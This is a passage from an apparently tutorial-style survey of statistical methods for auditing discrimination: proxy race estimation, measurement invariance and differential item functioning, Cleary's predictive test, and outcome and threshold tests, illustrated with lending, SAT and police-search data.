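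Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in North Carolina. They took about 1.85 million voters who had reported their race when registering, and assigned each one the average car-insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record and good credit. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and zip code, and compared the guesses with the reported race. Of the people they guessed were Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% white.

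The table shows how much more Black voters would pay than white voters, in dollars a month:

| Held fixed | Reported race | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.66 | 3.42 |
| Age and sex | 2.55 | 3.26 |
| Age, sex and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment | 1.74 | 2.27 |

To isolate the shrinkage, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race and reran the comparison with guessed labels. The gap fell from $2.66 to $1.71. With the actual premiums it rose to $3.42, so errors related to place more than offset the shrinkage. With nothing held fixed, the gap with white voters shrank from $3.55 to $3.32 for Hispanic voters and from $2.04 to $1.77 for Asian voters.

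The labels were least accurate in zip codes whose racial make-up differed most from the state's. Even after adjusting for that difference and for local incomes, the errors were related to the part of the premium that reported race did not explain. Because premiums in this dataset vary only by place, age and sex, place-related errors could affect the test more than they might in a lender's own records. But a checker who has only guessed labels cannot tell which effect is stronger.

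### Keeping the probabilities

Much of the error in the test's estimates comes from turning probabilities of group membership into labels. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analysed this practice and a common alternative, *weighting*, which counts someone with an 82% chance of belonging to group 0 as 0.82 of a member of group 0 and 0.18 of a member of group 1. Estimates from labels can be too high or too low, and they change with the cutoff for assigning a label.

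Weighting often shrinks the gap further. If everyone had a 50% chance of belonging to each group, for example, the two weighted approval rates would be the same, however differently the lender treated the groups. Weighting is accurate only if group makes no difference to approval among people with the same surname and address, but such differences are much of what the checker is looking for. McCartan and colleagues tested weighting on North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among white voters, but weighting put the gap at 24.1 points.

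They propose a method called BIRDiE, which instead assumes that surname does not predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and match on the other recorded features. Differences in outcomes between surnames then reveal differences between races. BIRDiE estimated the gap at 48.5 points, removing about 80% of the error. *ℓBISG* (2026) also considers this assumption more credible in many settings than the one behind weighting. The assumption would fail if a lender discriminated against certain names, or if a broad racial category contained groups with different surnames and different incomes. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) develops a related regression and suggests guessing race from surname alone when using addresses causes bias, though this makes the estimates less precise.

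A checker can also regress the decisions on the probabilities directly. In the earlier example, the applicants labelled group 1 might each have a 10% chance of belonging to group 0, and those labelled group 0 an 80% chance. Approval would then fall by 14 points as the probability rises by 0.7, or 20 points for a rise from 0 to 1, which is the true gap. Weighting would give about 10 points if the two labelled groups were the same size.

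*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows that using group probabilities instead of labels works under two main conditions. The probabilities must be right among people with the same controls, and they must add no information about the outcome once we know a person's group and controls. In a simulation that met both conditions, 95% confidence intervals based on the probabilities contained the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on labels were 39% narrower and contained it 1% of the time.

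Real data gave mixed results. Kurbucz estimated racial gaps in voter turnout in one North Carolina county, using surnames to guess race and holding the voting precinct fixed. The numbers are in standard deviations of turnout, relative to white voters:

| Group | Reported race | Probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −0.55 | −0.52 | −0.45 |
| Asian | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
| Black | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

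The probabilities did better for the two large gaps and worse for the small one. They failed badly on a set of American census records, where a model had predicted race from occupation and other features that directly affect income. For one combination of racial groups, the estimated income gap was about seven times the true one. A lender's checker would face the same problem if it used predictions of race based on features that also affect repayment.

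### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues avoid these assumptions and ask which gaps the records could possibly allow. The checker has one dataset with decisions and addresses, and another with addresses and race, but nothing that links a person's race to their decision. Within each area, the share of people who are both approved and in group 0 must lie between

max(0, d + q − 1) and min(d, q)

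where d is the share approved and q is the share in group 0.

In the same example, suppthe lender labelled 100 people as group 1 and 100 as group 0. Of the 100 people labelled group 1, 10 belong to group 0. The lender approved 58 of the 100, which could include anywhere from 0 to 10 of those 10. Of the 100 people labelled group 0, 80 belong to group 0. The lender approved 44 of the 100, which must include between 24 and 44 of those 80. In total, the lender approved between 24 and 54 of the 90 members of group 0. Group 1's approval rate could therefore be as much as 44 points higher than group 0's, or as much as 16 points lower. The true gap of 20 points lies within this range, but the records do not show which group has the higher rate.

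Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges when they used county and income to predict race in about 15,000 American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Every range contained both the true gap and a gap of zero. Assuming that the pattern changes smoothly with income narrowed the ranges only slightly. The ranges shrink when the checker can predict race or decisions very accurately. In the researchers' study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well, and the ranges were narrow.

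Lenders don't have their applicants' genetic data, but some applicants may be willing to state their race to someone other than the lender. Xin and colleagues point to a British government proposal for trusted third parties that would hold this information and run the comparisons without revealing anyone's race to the lender.

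## Testing whether a score means the same in each group

Even a checker who knows everyone's group and the reliability of the scores doesn't know the measurement bias, δ, and so has to test the score for *measurement invariance*. This means that equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group:

P(S = s | Q = q, A = 1) = P(S = s | Q = q, A = 0), for every s and q

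Computer scientists also use "invariance" in another sense. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) treats a model's internal representation of people as invariant if their group cannot be decoded from it. A measurement-invariant score, by contrast, can reveal a lot about someone's group if the groups really differ in qualification.

### Taking the score apart

Nobody observes Q, so the checker needs several measurements of it. Suppose the lender's score is the average of five payment records: credit card, car loan, phone, energy and rent. Psychologists call these *items* and describe them with a one-factor model:

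xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼ·Q + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is a person's record on item j. The intercept, τⱼ, is the record we expect from someone whose Q is zero. The loading, λⱼ, is how much the record improves with each extra point of Q, and eⱼ is noise.

The model assumes that the records have only Q in common, so the covariance between two records within a group should be λⱼ × λₖ × Var(Q). Comparing the covariances of different pairs shows the relative sizes of the loadings. Suppose every loading is 1, Q has a variance of 0.8 within each group, and the noise in each record has a variance of 1. Qualification then accounts for only 44% of the variance in a single record. Averaging five records cuts the noise variance to 0.2, which gives the score its reliability of 0.8.

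The checker fits this model to both groups at once and adds restrictions one at a time. If a restriction makes the fit significantly worse, the groups probably differ in that respect.

| What must match | Usual name | What a failure would mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Configural invariance | The five records reflect one quality in one group but not in the other |
| Loadings | Metric or weak invariance | An extra point of Q improves some records more in one group |
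| Intercepts | Scalar or strong invariance | Equally qualified people have different expected records |
| Error variances | Strict invariance | Records are noisier in one group |

A difference in intercepts produces δ. Under scalar invariance, equally qualified people have the same expected score, but the psychologist William Meredith warned in 1993 that unequal noise still changes their chances of selection. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) describes a widespread view that equal expected scores are enough in practice. For example, an applicant whose true qualification is half a point below the lender's cutoff has a 13% chance of scoring above it if the noise in the score has a variance of 0.2, and a 21% chance if the variance is 0.4. Applicants half a point above the cutoff are also more likely to score below it if they belong to the noisier group.

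### Looking for biased items

A checker can also examine items one by one. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if equally qualified people from different groups have different chances of doing well on it. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) credits the idea to Scheuneman, who applied it to exam questions in 1979.

Suppose the checker codes each rent record as clean or not. The checker can sort applicants by the average of their other four records and compare how many members of each group have a clean rent record at each level. This is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test again, with a clean record in place of a loan. A regression can also find biases that vary with qualification:

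log-odds of a clean rent record = a + b·M + c·A + d·(A × M)

where M is the average of the other four records. If d is zero and c is not, one group has better odds at every level, which is called uniform DIF. If d isn't zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as M rises. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, recommend looking at probabilities as well as log-odds. An advantage of 0.6 in log-odds turns a 50% chance of a clean record into 65%, but turns a 90% chance into only 94%.

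Two groups matched on M can still differ in average Q. The average of four records has a reliability of about 0.76, so if the true gap is 0.5, members of group 1 are on average about 0.12 points more qualified than members of group 0 with the same M. An unbiased rent record will therefore seem to favour group 1 slightly. Wallin and Huang note an exception for yes-or-no items that are all equally informative about Q. The total score then contains all the information the answers give about a person's Q, so matching on it causes no false alarms if none of the items is biased.

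An item can be flagged without being unfair. Q includes both willingness and ability to repay. Suppose card, car, phone and energy records mostly reflect willingness, while rent, as the largest bill, also depends on savings. If group 1 has more savings, its members will have better rent records than members of group 0 with the same M, but this gap will reflect a real difference in ability to repay. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) makes a similar point about exams, where a DIF flag captures only the overall effect of group membership. It proposes isolating components that the exam was not meant to measure, such as knowledge of English vocabulary, and estimating their effects separately.

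Biases can also cancel. If the rent record overstates group 1 by one point and the phone record understates it by one point, the average score has no bias. But a lender that gives extra weight to rent will still favour group 1.

### Every comparison needs an anchor

If group 1's average is 0.5 points higher on all five records, the groups might really differ by 0.5, or they might differ by 0.25 with every record overstating group 1 by another 0.25. Both explanations predict the same data, so no test on these records can distinguish them. But a lender that bases its loans on the score alone treats equally qualified people alike under the first explanation and favours group 1 under the second.

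Adding any amount c to the true gap and subtracting λⱼ·c from the bias of each item j leaves the expected records unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that, in a standard model for yes-or-no items, unlimited data on three or more items would leave only this shift undecided. The checker can settle it with an *anchor*, an item known to be unbiased.

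Suppose the gap is 0.5 on four of the records but 1.5 on rent, perhaps because group 1's landlords rarely report late payments. The average gap is then 0.7. The conclusion depends on which item the checker trusts:

| Record | Gap between groups | Bias if the card is the anchor | Bias if rent is the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, car, phone and energy | 0.5 each | 0 | −1 each |
| Rent | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
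| Score (average of all five) | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Two versions fit the data equally well. If the card is the anchor, the true gap is 0.5 and the score overstates group 1, but if rent is the anchor, the true gap is 1.5 and the score understates group 1.

This problem affected a large study of the SAT, an American college admissions test. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) used data on students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. It treated critical reading, mathematics and writing as three measurements of one ability, with critical reading as the anchor. Black students' maths scores were on average 0.35 standard deviations lower than those of white students with the same estimated ability, and Hispanic students' were 0.19 lower. Writing scores showed almost no difference. The maths section may have understated these students' ability, but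 Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in maths achievement might have been larger than the gap in reading. If they had used maths as the anchor, reading and writing would have seemed to overstate Black students' ability.

When nobody knows which items are unbiased, Chen and colleagues choose the true gap that minimizes the sum of the absolute biases. For the lender's five records, a true gap of 0.5 gives a total bias of 1, and a true gap of 1.5 gives a total of 4, so the method picks 0.5. When the loadings are equal, the method picks the median gap, which is correct whenever more than half of the items are unbiased. But biases often have a common source. If the car, phone and rent records all came from a credit bureau that overstated group 1 by one point, the median gap would be 1.5, and the checker would wrongly conclude that the two accurate records were biased against group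 1.

Another common approach is to start with a provisional anchor, drop items that look biased and repeat until the list stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that the remaining items may still be biased even when the list is stable. Ordinary p-values are also unreliable after this search, because the checker used the same data to choose the anchors and to test the other items.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) tested anchors in simulations where four of eight survey questions were biased. A model anchored on the four unbiased questions recovered the true gap between groups even when the bias was large, and it was more accurate than averaging all eight in nearly all conditions. The researchers knew which questions were unbiased because they had generated the data. Someone checking a lender's decisions has to find this out another way, for example by comparing a sample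 of recorded card payments from each group with bank statements.

Many permitted features, such as income, are single numbers with no items to compare. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) adapts the factor model to single survey questions. But with only one measurement, separating bias from a real difference in averages depends entirely on assumptions or outside evidence.

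### Cleary's predictive test

In 1968 the psychologist Anne Cleary, who was studying college grades, proposed a definition of test bias that doesn't use Q. Under her definition, an unbiased test has *predictive invariance*, meaning that people with the same score have the same expected outcome, whatever their group. For the lender, the checker fits a model that predicts repayment from score and group membership. The score passes if group membership doesn't improve the prediction.

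Let Y again be the amount repaid, and suppose it equals Q plus chance variation. The average difference in repayment between members of groups 1 and 0 with the same score is then (1 − r)μ − rδ, the same expression that produced the false gaps in loans. With μ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, three scores give these results:

| Measurement bias (δ) | Do equally qualified people score the same on average? | Extra repayment by group 1 at the same score | Cleary's test |
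|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.1 | Fails |
| 0.125 | No | 0 | Passes |
| 0.25 | No | −0.1 | Fails |

The unbiased score fails the test because it is noisy. The score that passes is the unbiased score plus a bonus of 0.125 for belonging to group 1, which overstates that group's scores by exactly enough to offset the effect of the noise. A law against using A would forbid the lender from adding that bonus itself.

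Roger Millsap proved in the 1990s that, in the one-factor model, the two kinds of invariance generally conflict when groups differ in the quality the test measures. Both can hold if μ is zero or the score contains no noise. Both can also hold by chance, for example if members of group 1 repaid 0.1 less than equally qualified members of group 0. Otherwise, if the checker has good reason to think the groups differ, passing Cleary's test is evidence that the score is biased as a measurement.

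Culpepper and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on the SAT data. Black students' first-year college grades were on average 0.19 points lower than those of white students with the same scores and school grades. An unbiased but noisy test would produce a gap in this direction if the groups differed in ability. But the gap was still 0.17 points after the researchers allowed for noise and for the difference in maths, so these factors seem to explain little of it. The number of yearly college intakes with a statistically significant gap fell proportionally more, from 153 to 114 out of 247. The corrected figures also depend on critical reading being a valid anchor.

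Outcomes can also serve as an anchor. If repayment depends on Q in the same way in both groups, the gap in average repayment shows the true gap in Q. If the recorded scores differ by 0.5 on average and repayment differs by 0.25, then μ and δ are both 0.25. This method requires accurate outcomes for everyone, but the lender knows only whether the people it approved have repaid, and even those records may be biased.

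### Unbiased scores with unequal error rates

A measurement-invariant score gives equally qualified people the same chance of approval. It might seem to follow that the lender's mistakes will be equally common in both groups, but Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, showed that they usually won't be. They call a selection procedure *selection invariant* if four rates are the same in every group:

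- sensitivity, the share of suitable people whom it accepts
- specificity, the share of unsuitable people whom it rejects
- positive predictive value, the share of accepted people who are suitable
- negative predictive value, the share of rejected people who are unsuitable.

Mistakes are most common near the cutoff. In a group with a lower average, more of the suitable people are only just suitable, so bad luck is more likely to push them below the cutoff. Borsboom and colleagues give an example in which everyone is suitable, because everyone's true ability is above zero. In the lower group, 80% of people have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2. In the higher group, these proportions are reversed. The test adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 and rejects anyone who scores below zero. In both groups, it wrongly rejects 16% of people with an ability of 1 and 2% of people with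 an ability of 2. But overall, in another case of Simpson's paradox, it rejects 13% of the lower group and 5% of the higher group.

In the general proof, a whole group shifts up the ability scale. As the group's average rises, fewer of its suitable members are near the cutoff, and a larger share of the people who pass are suitable. Sensitivity and positive predictive value therefore rise, while specificity and negative predictive value fall. If two groups have the same spread but different averages, all four rates differ between them.

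In simulations with groups one standard deviation apart, sensitivity differed between groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and positive predictive value by as much as 20 points when the test was unreliable. More reliable tests reduce these gaps, but Borsboom and colleagues warn that a test may be less reliable among applicants than in the general population, because people who apply to the same place tend to be similar. If the variance of Q among the lender's applicants were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the unbiased score would have a reliability of 0.67 and would fail Cleary's test by 0.17 instead of 0.1.

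*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected part of this work. When the groups also have different spreads, the original paper had the inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value the wrong way round. In the case it described, both rates are higher in the group with the wider spread. The original paper also set the cutoff for suitability at zero, supposedly for convenience, but the direction of the inequalities depends on how many standard deviations each group's average lies from the cutoff.

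The main conclusion still holds, and Heesen and Romeijn proved it under weaker assumptions. Abilities need not follow a bell curve, as long as people with more ability are more likely to be accepted. Heesen and Romeijn compare their result with two well-known 2017 results about algorithms, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. Those show that if two groups contain different shares of suitable people, equal sensitivity and specificity rule out equal predictive values. Measurement invariance is a stronger assumption, and it generally makes sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values differ between the groups.

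### Comparing two people with the same score

Loan officers know an applicant's score, not their true qualification. They therefore need to know whether two people with the same score are equally qualified on average, which Sočan calls *person comparison invariance*. A European guide to reviewing psychological tests says that scalar invariance allows such comparisons, but Sočan shows that it doesn't. If intercepts and loadings match, the expected difference in true qualification between two people with the same score is

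κ(1 − ω₁) + (ω₁ − ω₀)·C

Here κ is the true gap between the groups, ω₁ and ω₀ are the score's reliabilities in groups 1 and 0, and C is how far the score is above group 0's average, on the scale of Q. For the lender, whose score is equally reliable in both groups, the formula gives the same 0.1 as before at every score. Person comparison invariance is a special case of predictive invariance in which the outcome is Q itself, so an unbiased score fails both by the same amount.

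If the reliabilities differ, the size of the problem varies with the score. Sočan reanalysed Slovenian data on a ten-question resilience scale, scored from 0 to 40, that had passed the test of scalar invariance for people with more and less education. The more educated group was 0.34 standard deviations more resilient on average, and the scale's reliability was 0.79 for them and 0.84 for the less educated group. Two people from different groups who both scored about 33 had the same expected resilience. If they shared a lower score, the more educated person was probably more resilient, and if they shared a higher one, the less educated person probably was.

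Sočan tentatively treats differences below 0.2 standard deviations as negligible. By that standard, only comparisons of people who scored 12 or less on the resilience scale were notably biased. The lender's difference of 0.1 would also be negligible.

### Which kind of invariance makes a test unbiased?

Borsboom and colleagues argue for measurement invariance. If predictive invariance defined an unbiased test, a test could count as unbiased while giving people of equal ability different scores because of their ethnicity. A test publisher could "remove" bias by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group. The verdict would also depend on which outcome the checker chose and when they measured it. Reversing the regression, so that it predicts scores from outcomes, can make the same test look biased against the other group, as happened with reverse regression in pay cases.

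Professional standards for testing in the United States nevertheless define predictive bias by observed scores. Colleges and employers choose people by their scores, so they care whether those scores predict equally well for everyone. Some psychologists go further and argue that questions about unobservable true scores are meaningless. Culpepper and colleagues reply that studying underlying abilities can help explain why predictions differ between groups. But this approach has a weakness, since the SAT study's findings about bias depended on an anchor that the researchers had to choose.

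*Predictive validities* (2009) criticises Cleary's definition for leading to the "absurd conclusion" that tests, if biased at all, favour minorities. It prefers a definition that Nancy Cole proposed in 1973, which compares how often people in each group who would succeed are accepted. By that definition, the same tests are biased against minorities. When groups differ, an unbiased but noisy test can produce both results, with accepted members of the lower-scoring group doing worse than their scores predict and its capable members being more likely to be rejected.

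Measurement invariance is the relevant standard for checking whether a lender treats equally qualified people alike. Cleary's test is more relevant to whether the lender could predict repayment better by using A. With the unbiased score it could, because members of group 1 repay 0.1 more at the same score. Howard Wainer, a statistician whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, would allow a doctor to use this kind of group information in a diagnosis, where the goal is accuracy, but not in a selection test, which is a contest and has to be fair to the competitors.

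### What AI scores claim to measure

The same questions apply to the outputs of AI systems, which are often presented as measuring things that nobody can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call these things *constructs* and argue that many of the harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, is presented as measuring the risk of reoffending, but it counts someone as a reoffender if they are arrested again within two years. This measure misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests.

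Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed. An algorithm scored one experienced New York teacher's effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They also recommend checking *construct validity*, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. A checker can look at whether the inputs cover everything that matters, whether the score agrees with other measures of the same thing, whether it predicts related outcomes, and whether it also reflects something it should not. But agreement between measures can be misleading, because two crime-risk scores based on arrests will tend to agree even if both have the same bias.

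In psychology, a measure has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't mistakenly capture something else. A depression questionnaire, for example, should not mainly measure anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) develops a statistical test for this failure in algorithms. It draws on a method for checking whether a measure predicts outcomes linked to its intended construct better than outcomes linked to another. For the lender, this could mean checking whether the score predicts repayment better than it predicts inherited wealth. Psychologists can usually compare several measures of each construct, but an auditor typically has only one measure of what the algorithm should not capture.

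*FairTree* (2026) adapts a method for finding biased exam questions to machine-learning models. The original method repeatedly splits people by characteristics such as age and sex to find subgroups for which the questions work differently. This can reveal problems that comparing one characteristic at a time would miss, such as a question biased only against older women.

A lender could also use a factor model to build better inputs, but fitting a separate scale for each group can erase real differences along with the bias. Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this on predictions of patients' health. They combined several kinds of healthcare cost into one input, using either a common scale for Black and white patients or a separate scale for each group. The separate scales gave both groups the same average. In simulations,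 they made predictions less accurate, and the predictions became more miscalibrated by race as the real difference in costs grew. But the simulated costs measured the same thing in both groups, so a common scale was bound to be appropriate.

On real records of about 48,000 patients, the choice of scale made almost no difference. The average squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with the common scale and 1.008 with separate scales. Even with the common scale, Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure than white patients with the same predicted risk.

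## Comparing how accepted people turn out

Comparing approval rates can mislead, because the lender may have known something about its applicants that the records leave out. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which avoids this problem by comparing how often accepted members of each group succeed. If borrowers from group 0 repay more often than borrowers from group 1, the lender seems to have approved only unusually safe applicants from group 0, so it probably held that group to a stricter standard.

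*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2023) traces to Becker the idea that people who discriminate act as though their prejudice were worth some cost to them. For example, a lender gives up money when it refuses a member of group 0 with a 90% chance of repaying and lends to a member of group 1 with an 80% chance. This loss should show up in the repayments, whatever the lender saw in the files.

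Researchers have applied the test to loans, hiring, journal publication and, most often, police searches. A search succeeds if it finds contraband. Because people don't want to be searched, the warning sign is a *low* success rate for a group, which suggests that officers searched its members on weaker evidence.

### Why average success can mislead

Suppose a lender approves everyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying. Some white applicants have a 95% chance, some Black applicants have a 99% chance, and the rest of both groups have a 50% chance. The lender approves only the applicants above 90%, so 95% of its white borrowers and 99% of its Black borrowers repay. Although everyone faced the same 90% bar, the outcome test would suggest that Black applicants faced a higher one.

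Becker's argument is about the marginal applicant, who only just gets in, but the test measures the average outcome for everyone accepted, including people far above the threshold. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*, and the legal scholar Ian Ayres analysed it in detail in 2002.

Infra-marginality can also hide real discrimination. Suppose a lender approves members of group 1 with at least a 70% chance of repaying but requires 80% from group 0:

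| Chance of repaying | Applicants from group 1 | Applicants from group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 50 |
| 75% | 50 | 50 |

The lender approves all 100 members of group 1, and 85% of them repay. It approves only the 50 safer members of group 0, and 85% of them repay too. The outcome test shows no difference between the groups, although the lender refused 50 people from group 0 who were just as safe as 50 people it approved from group 1.

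In 2001 Knowles and colleagues tried to justify the test for police searches with an economic model. In their model, drivers who expect more searches carry less contraband, until everyone in a group is equally likely to have some, so the average driver is as likely to have contraband as the marginal one. But this requires drivers to know exactly how likely the police are to search them.

### Estimating the bar itself

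Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The problem of infra-marginality in outcome tests for discrimination*, proposed estimating the bar directly. Their *threshold test* assumes that each police search happens in three steps:

1. An officer stops a driver of race g in department d and judges the probability, p, that the driver has contraband. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It has a mean, m, and a concentration, k, which is higher when the probabilities are closer together.
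2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the threshold for that race in that department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is then P(p ≥ t), and the success rate is the average of p among drivers with p ≥ t. The model doesn't require a record of why an officer found someone suspicious, because nervousness, a smell of drugs and anything else nobody recorded all contribute to the spread of p.

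Each race in each department has three unknowns (m, k and t) but only two observed rates, which are too few to determine them. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two invented groups, red and blue. Officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For blue drivers, the rates are 64% and 44%. One explanation is that officers search red drivers above a 30% risk and blue drivers above 35%. Another is that the thresholds are 30% for red and 25% for blue, and that blue drivers' risks are more spread out. Both explanations predict exactly the same rates, but the first implies discrimination against red drivers and the second against blue drivers.

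The researchers therefore add structure, by assuming that race and department contribute separately to each distribution:

log-odds of m = (a term for race) + (a term for department)

log k = (a term for race) + (a term for department)

For four races and 100 departments, the method reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, which is fewer than the 800 observed rates. It also pulls the estimates for departments with few stops towards typical values.

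Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014:

| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test suggests discrimination against Black, Hispanic and Asian drivers. The threshold test also suggests discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers, but its estimated threshold for Asian drivers is about the same as for white drivers. In 42 of the 100 departments, search rates and success rates conflicted, with one suggesting discrimination against Black drivers and the other suggesting discrimination against white drivers.

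Raleigh was one of these departments. Its officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband on 16% and 13% of those they searched. By Becker's reasoning they discriminated against white drivers, but the threshold test estimated a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%). Under the test's model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because more Black drivers were obviously high-risk. This is plausible, because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband. Simoiu and colleagues also argue that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research, but this argument is weaker because it relies on the results of other discrimination tests.

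### How much the model matters

Several checks support the North Carolina results. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week, the thresholds hardly differed. The gaps also remained in artificial data in which thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop. When the researchers counted only probable-cause searches and excluded those that might have depended on a driver being on probation, Black and Hispanic drivers still faced lower thresholds. But the estimates changed a lot, to 8% for Black drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers, 38% for Asian drivers and 40% for white drivers. The direction of the gaps therefore seems more reliable than their size.

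The test can also go wrong if officers have a legitimate reason to use different thresholds and that reason is related to race. For example, officers may search on less evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and the North Carolina records don't include the suspected offence.

The example of the red and blue drivers shows that a model can fit the data well and still be wrong. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) made the test about 100 times faster by replacing the beta distribution, and applied it to 2.7 million stops in New York. In their version, officers see a signal that follows one bell curve for people with weapons and another for people without. The two curves must have the same spread, because otherwise a stronger signal could mean a lower risk, and a cutoff on the signal would not be a cutoff on risk.

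In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) ran the threshold test separately on New York stops made in daylight and in darkness around dusk. Officers find it harder to see someone's race in the dark, so their thresholds might change at nightfall, but the risk that people of a given race pose should stay about the same. But the test estimated very different distributions of risk in daylight and darkness, which suggests a problem with its estimates. Yuan and Ye's version therefore requires the same distribution in both and doesn't allow the threshold to rise after dark. In simulations, it detected more of the real bias but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The simulated data satisfied both assumptions, which gave their version an advantage.

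### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, propose a *robust outcome test* that avoids estimating thresholds. If a group's members got loans less often, and those who got them repaid more often, the test indicates that the group faced a higher bar for loans. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

Let R be an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the lender knows. The theorem requires

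P(A = 1 | R = x)

to move in only one direction as x increases. In other words, as we go from risky applicants to safe ones, group 1's share of them must either never fall or never rise. Statisticians call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. It holds, for example, when both groups' chances follow beta curves that cross exactly once. If the lender approves everyone above a bar, which may differ between the groups, and the property holds, then a group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must have faced a higher bar.

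Under this condition, one group is stronger at every bar, meaning that at least as large a share of it passes and those who pass repay at least as often. For the proof, suppose group 0 has the lower approval rate and the higher repayment rate, but its bar is no higher than group 1's. Group 0 cannot be the stronger group, because then its approval rate would be at least as high as group 1's, and it cannot be the weaker group, because then its repayment rate would be no higher. So group 0's bar must be higher.

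A more general version of the theorem covers amounts repaid and lenders whose approval rate rises gradually with R. We can therefore try the test on the invented lender. Suppose a loan officer can see true qualification, Q, which has a variance of 0.8 in each group and averages 0.5 points higher in group 1. The amount repaid is Q plus chance variation. The officer approves members of group 0 with a Q above 1, which is 13% of them, and they repay 1.45 on average. For group 1, the results depend on the bar:

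| Group 1's bar | Group 1 approved | Average repaid by group 1 | Outcome test: higher bar for | Robust test: higher bar for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41% | 1.35 | Group 0 | Group 0 |
| 0.85 | 35% | 1.45 | Neither | Inconclusive |
| 1 | 29% | 1.56 | Group 1 | Inconclusive |
| 1.3 | 19% | 1.79 | Group 1 | Inconclusive |
| 1.6 | 11% | 2.03 | Group 1 | Group 1 |

The outcome test gives the wrong result in the second and third rows. The robust test doesn't wrongly indicate discrimination, but it misses the discrimination in the second and fourth rows. It detects discrimination only if group 1's bar is more than about 0.15 points lower than group 0's or more than 0.5 points higher. A larger true gap, μ, would widen the range of differences it misses, because the stronger group would tend to have higher approval and repayment rates even when the bars differed.

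If the spreads differ, the robust test can be wrong as well as inconclusive. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a lender applies the same bar to everyone, a 50% chance of repaying. The lender approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test would wrongly indicate that the second group faced a higher bar. The second group's chances of repaying are more spread out, so the lender can more easily tell that group's good risks from its bad ones.

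Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about loans, reoffending, police searches and law students' bar exam results, and it held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of thresholds. The test's conclusive results were almost always correct. It was inconclusive most often for law school admissions, where the groups' pass rates differed most. The risk estimates used in these checks were approximate, partly because the researchers had repayment data only for people who got loans.

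They also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people. They could not check the condition directly in the California data, so the results depend on risk being distributed there roughly as it was in the earlier policing data. The test also doesn't measure how large the discrimination is.

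### Following the rejected papers

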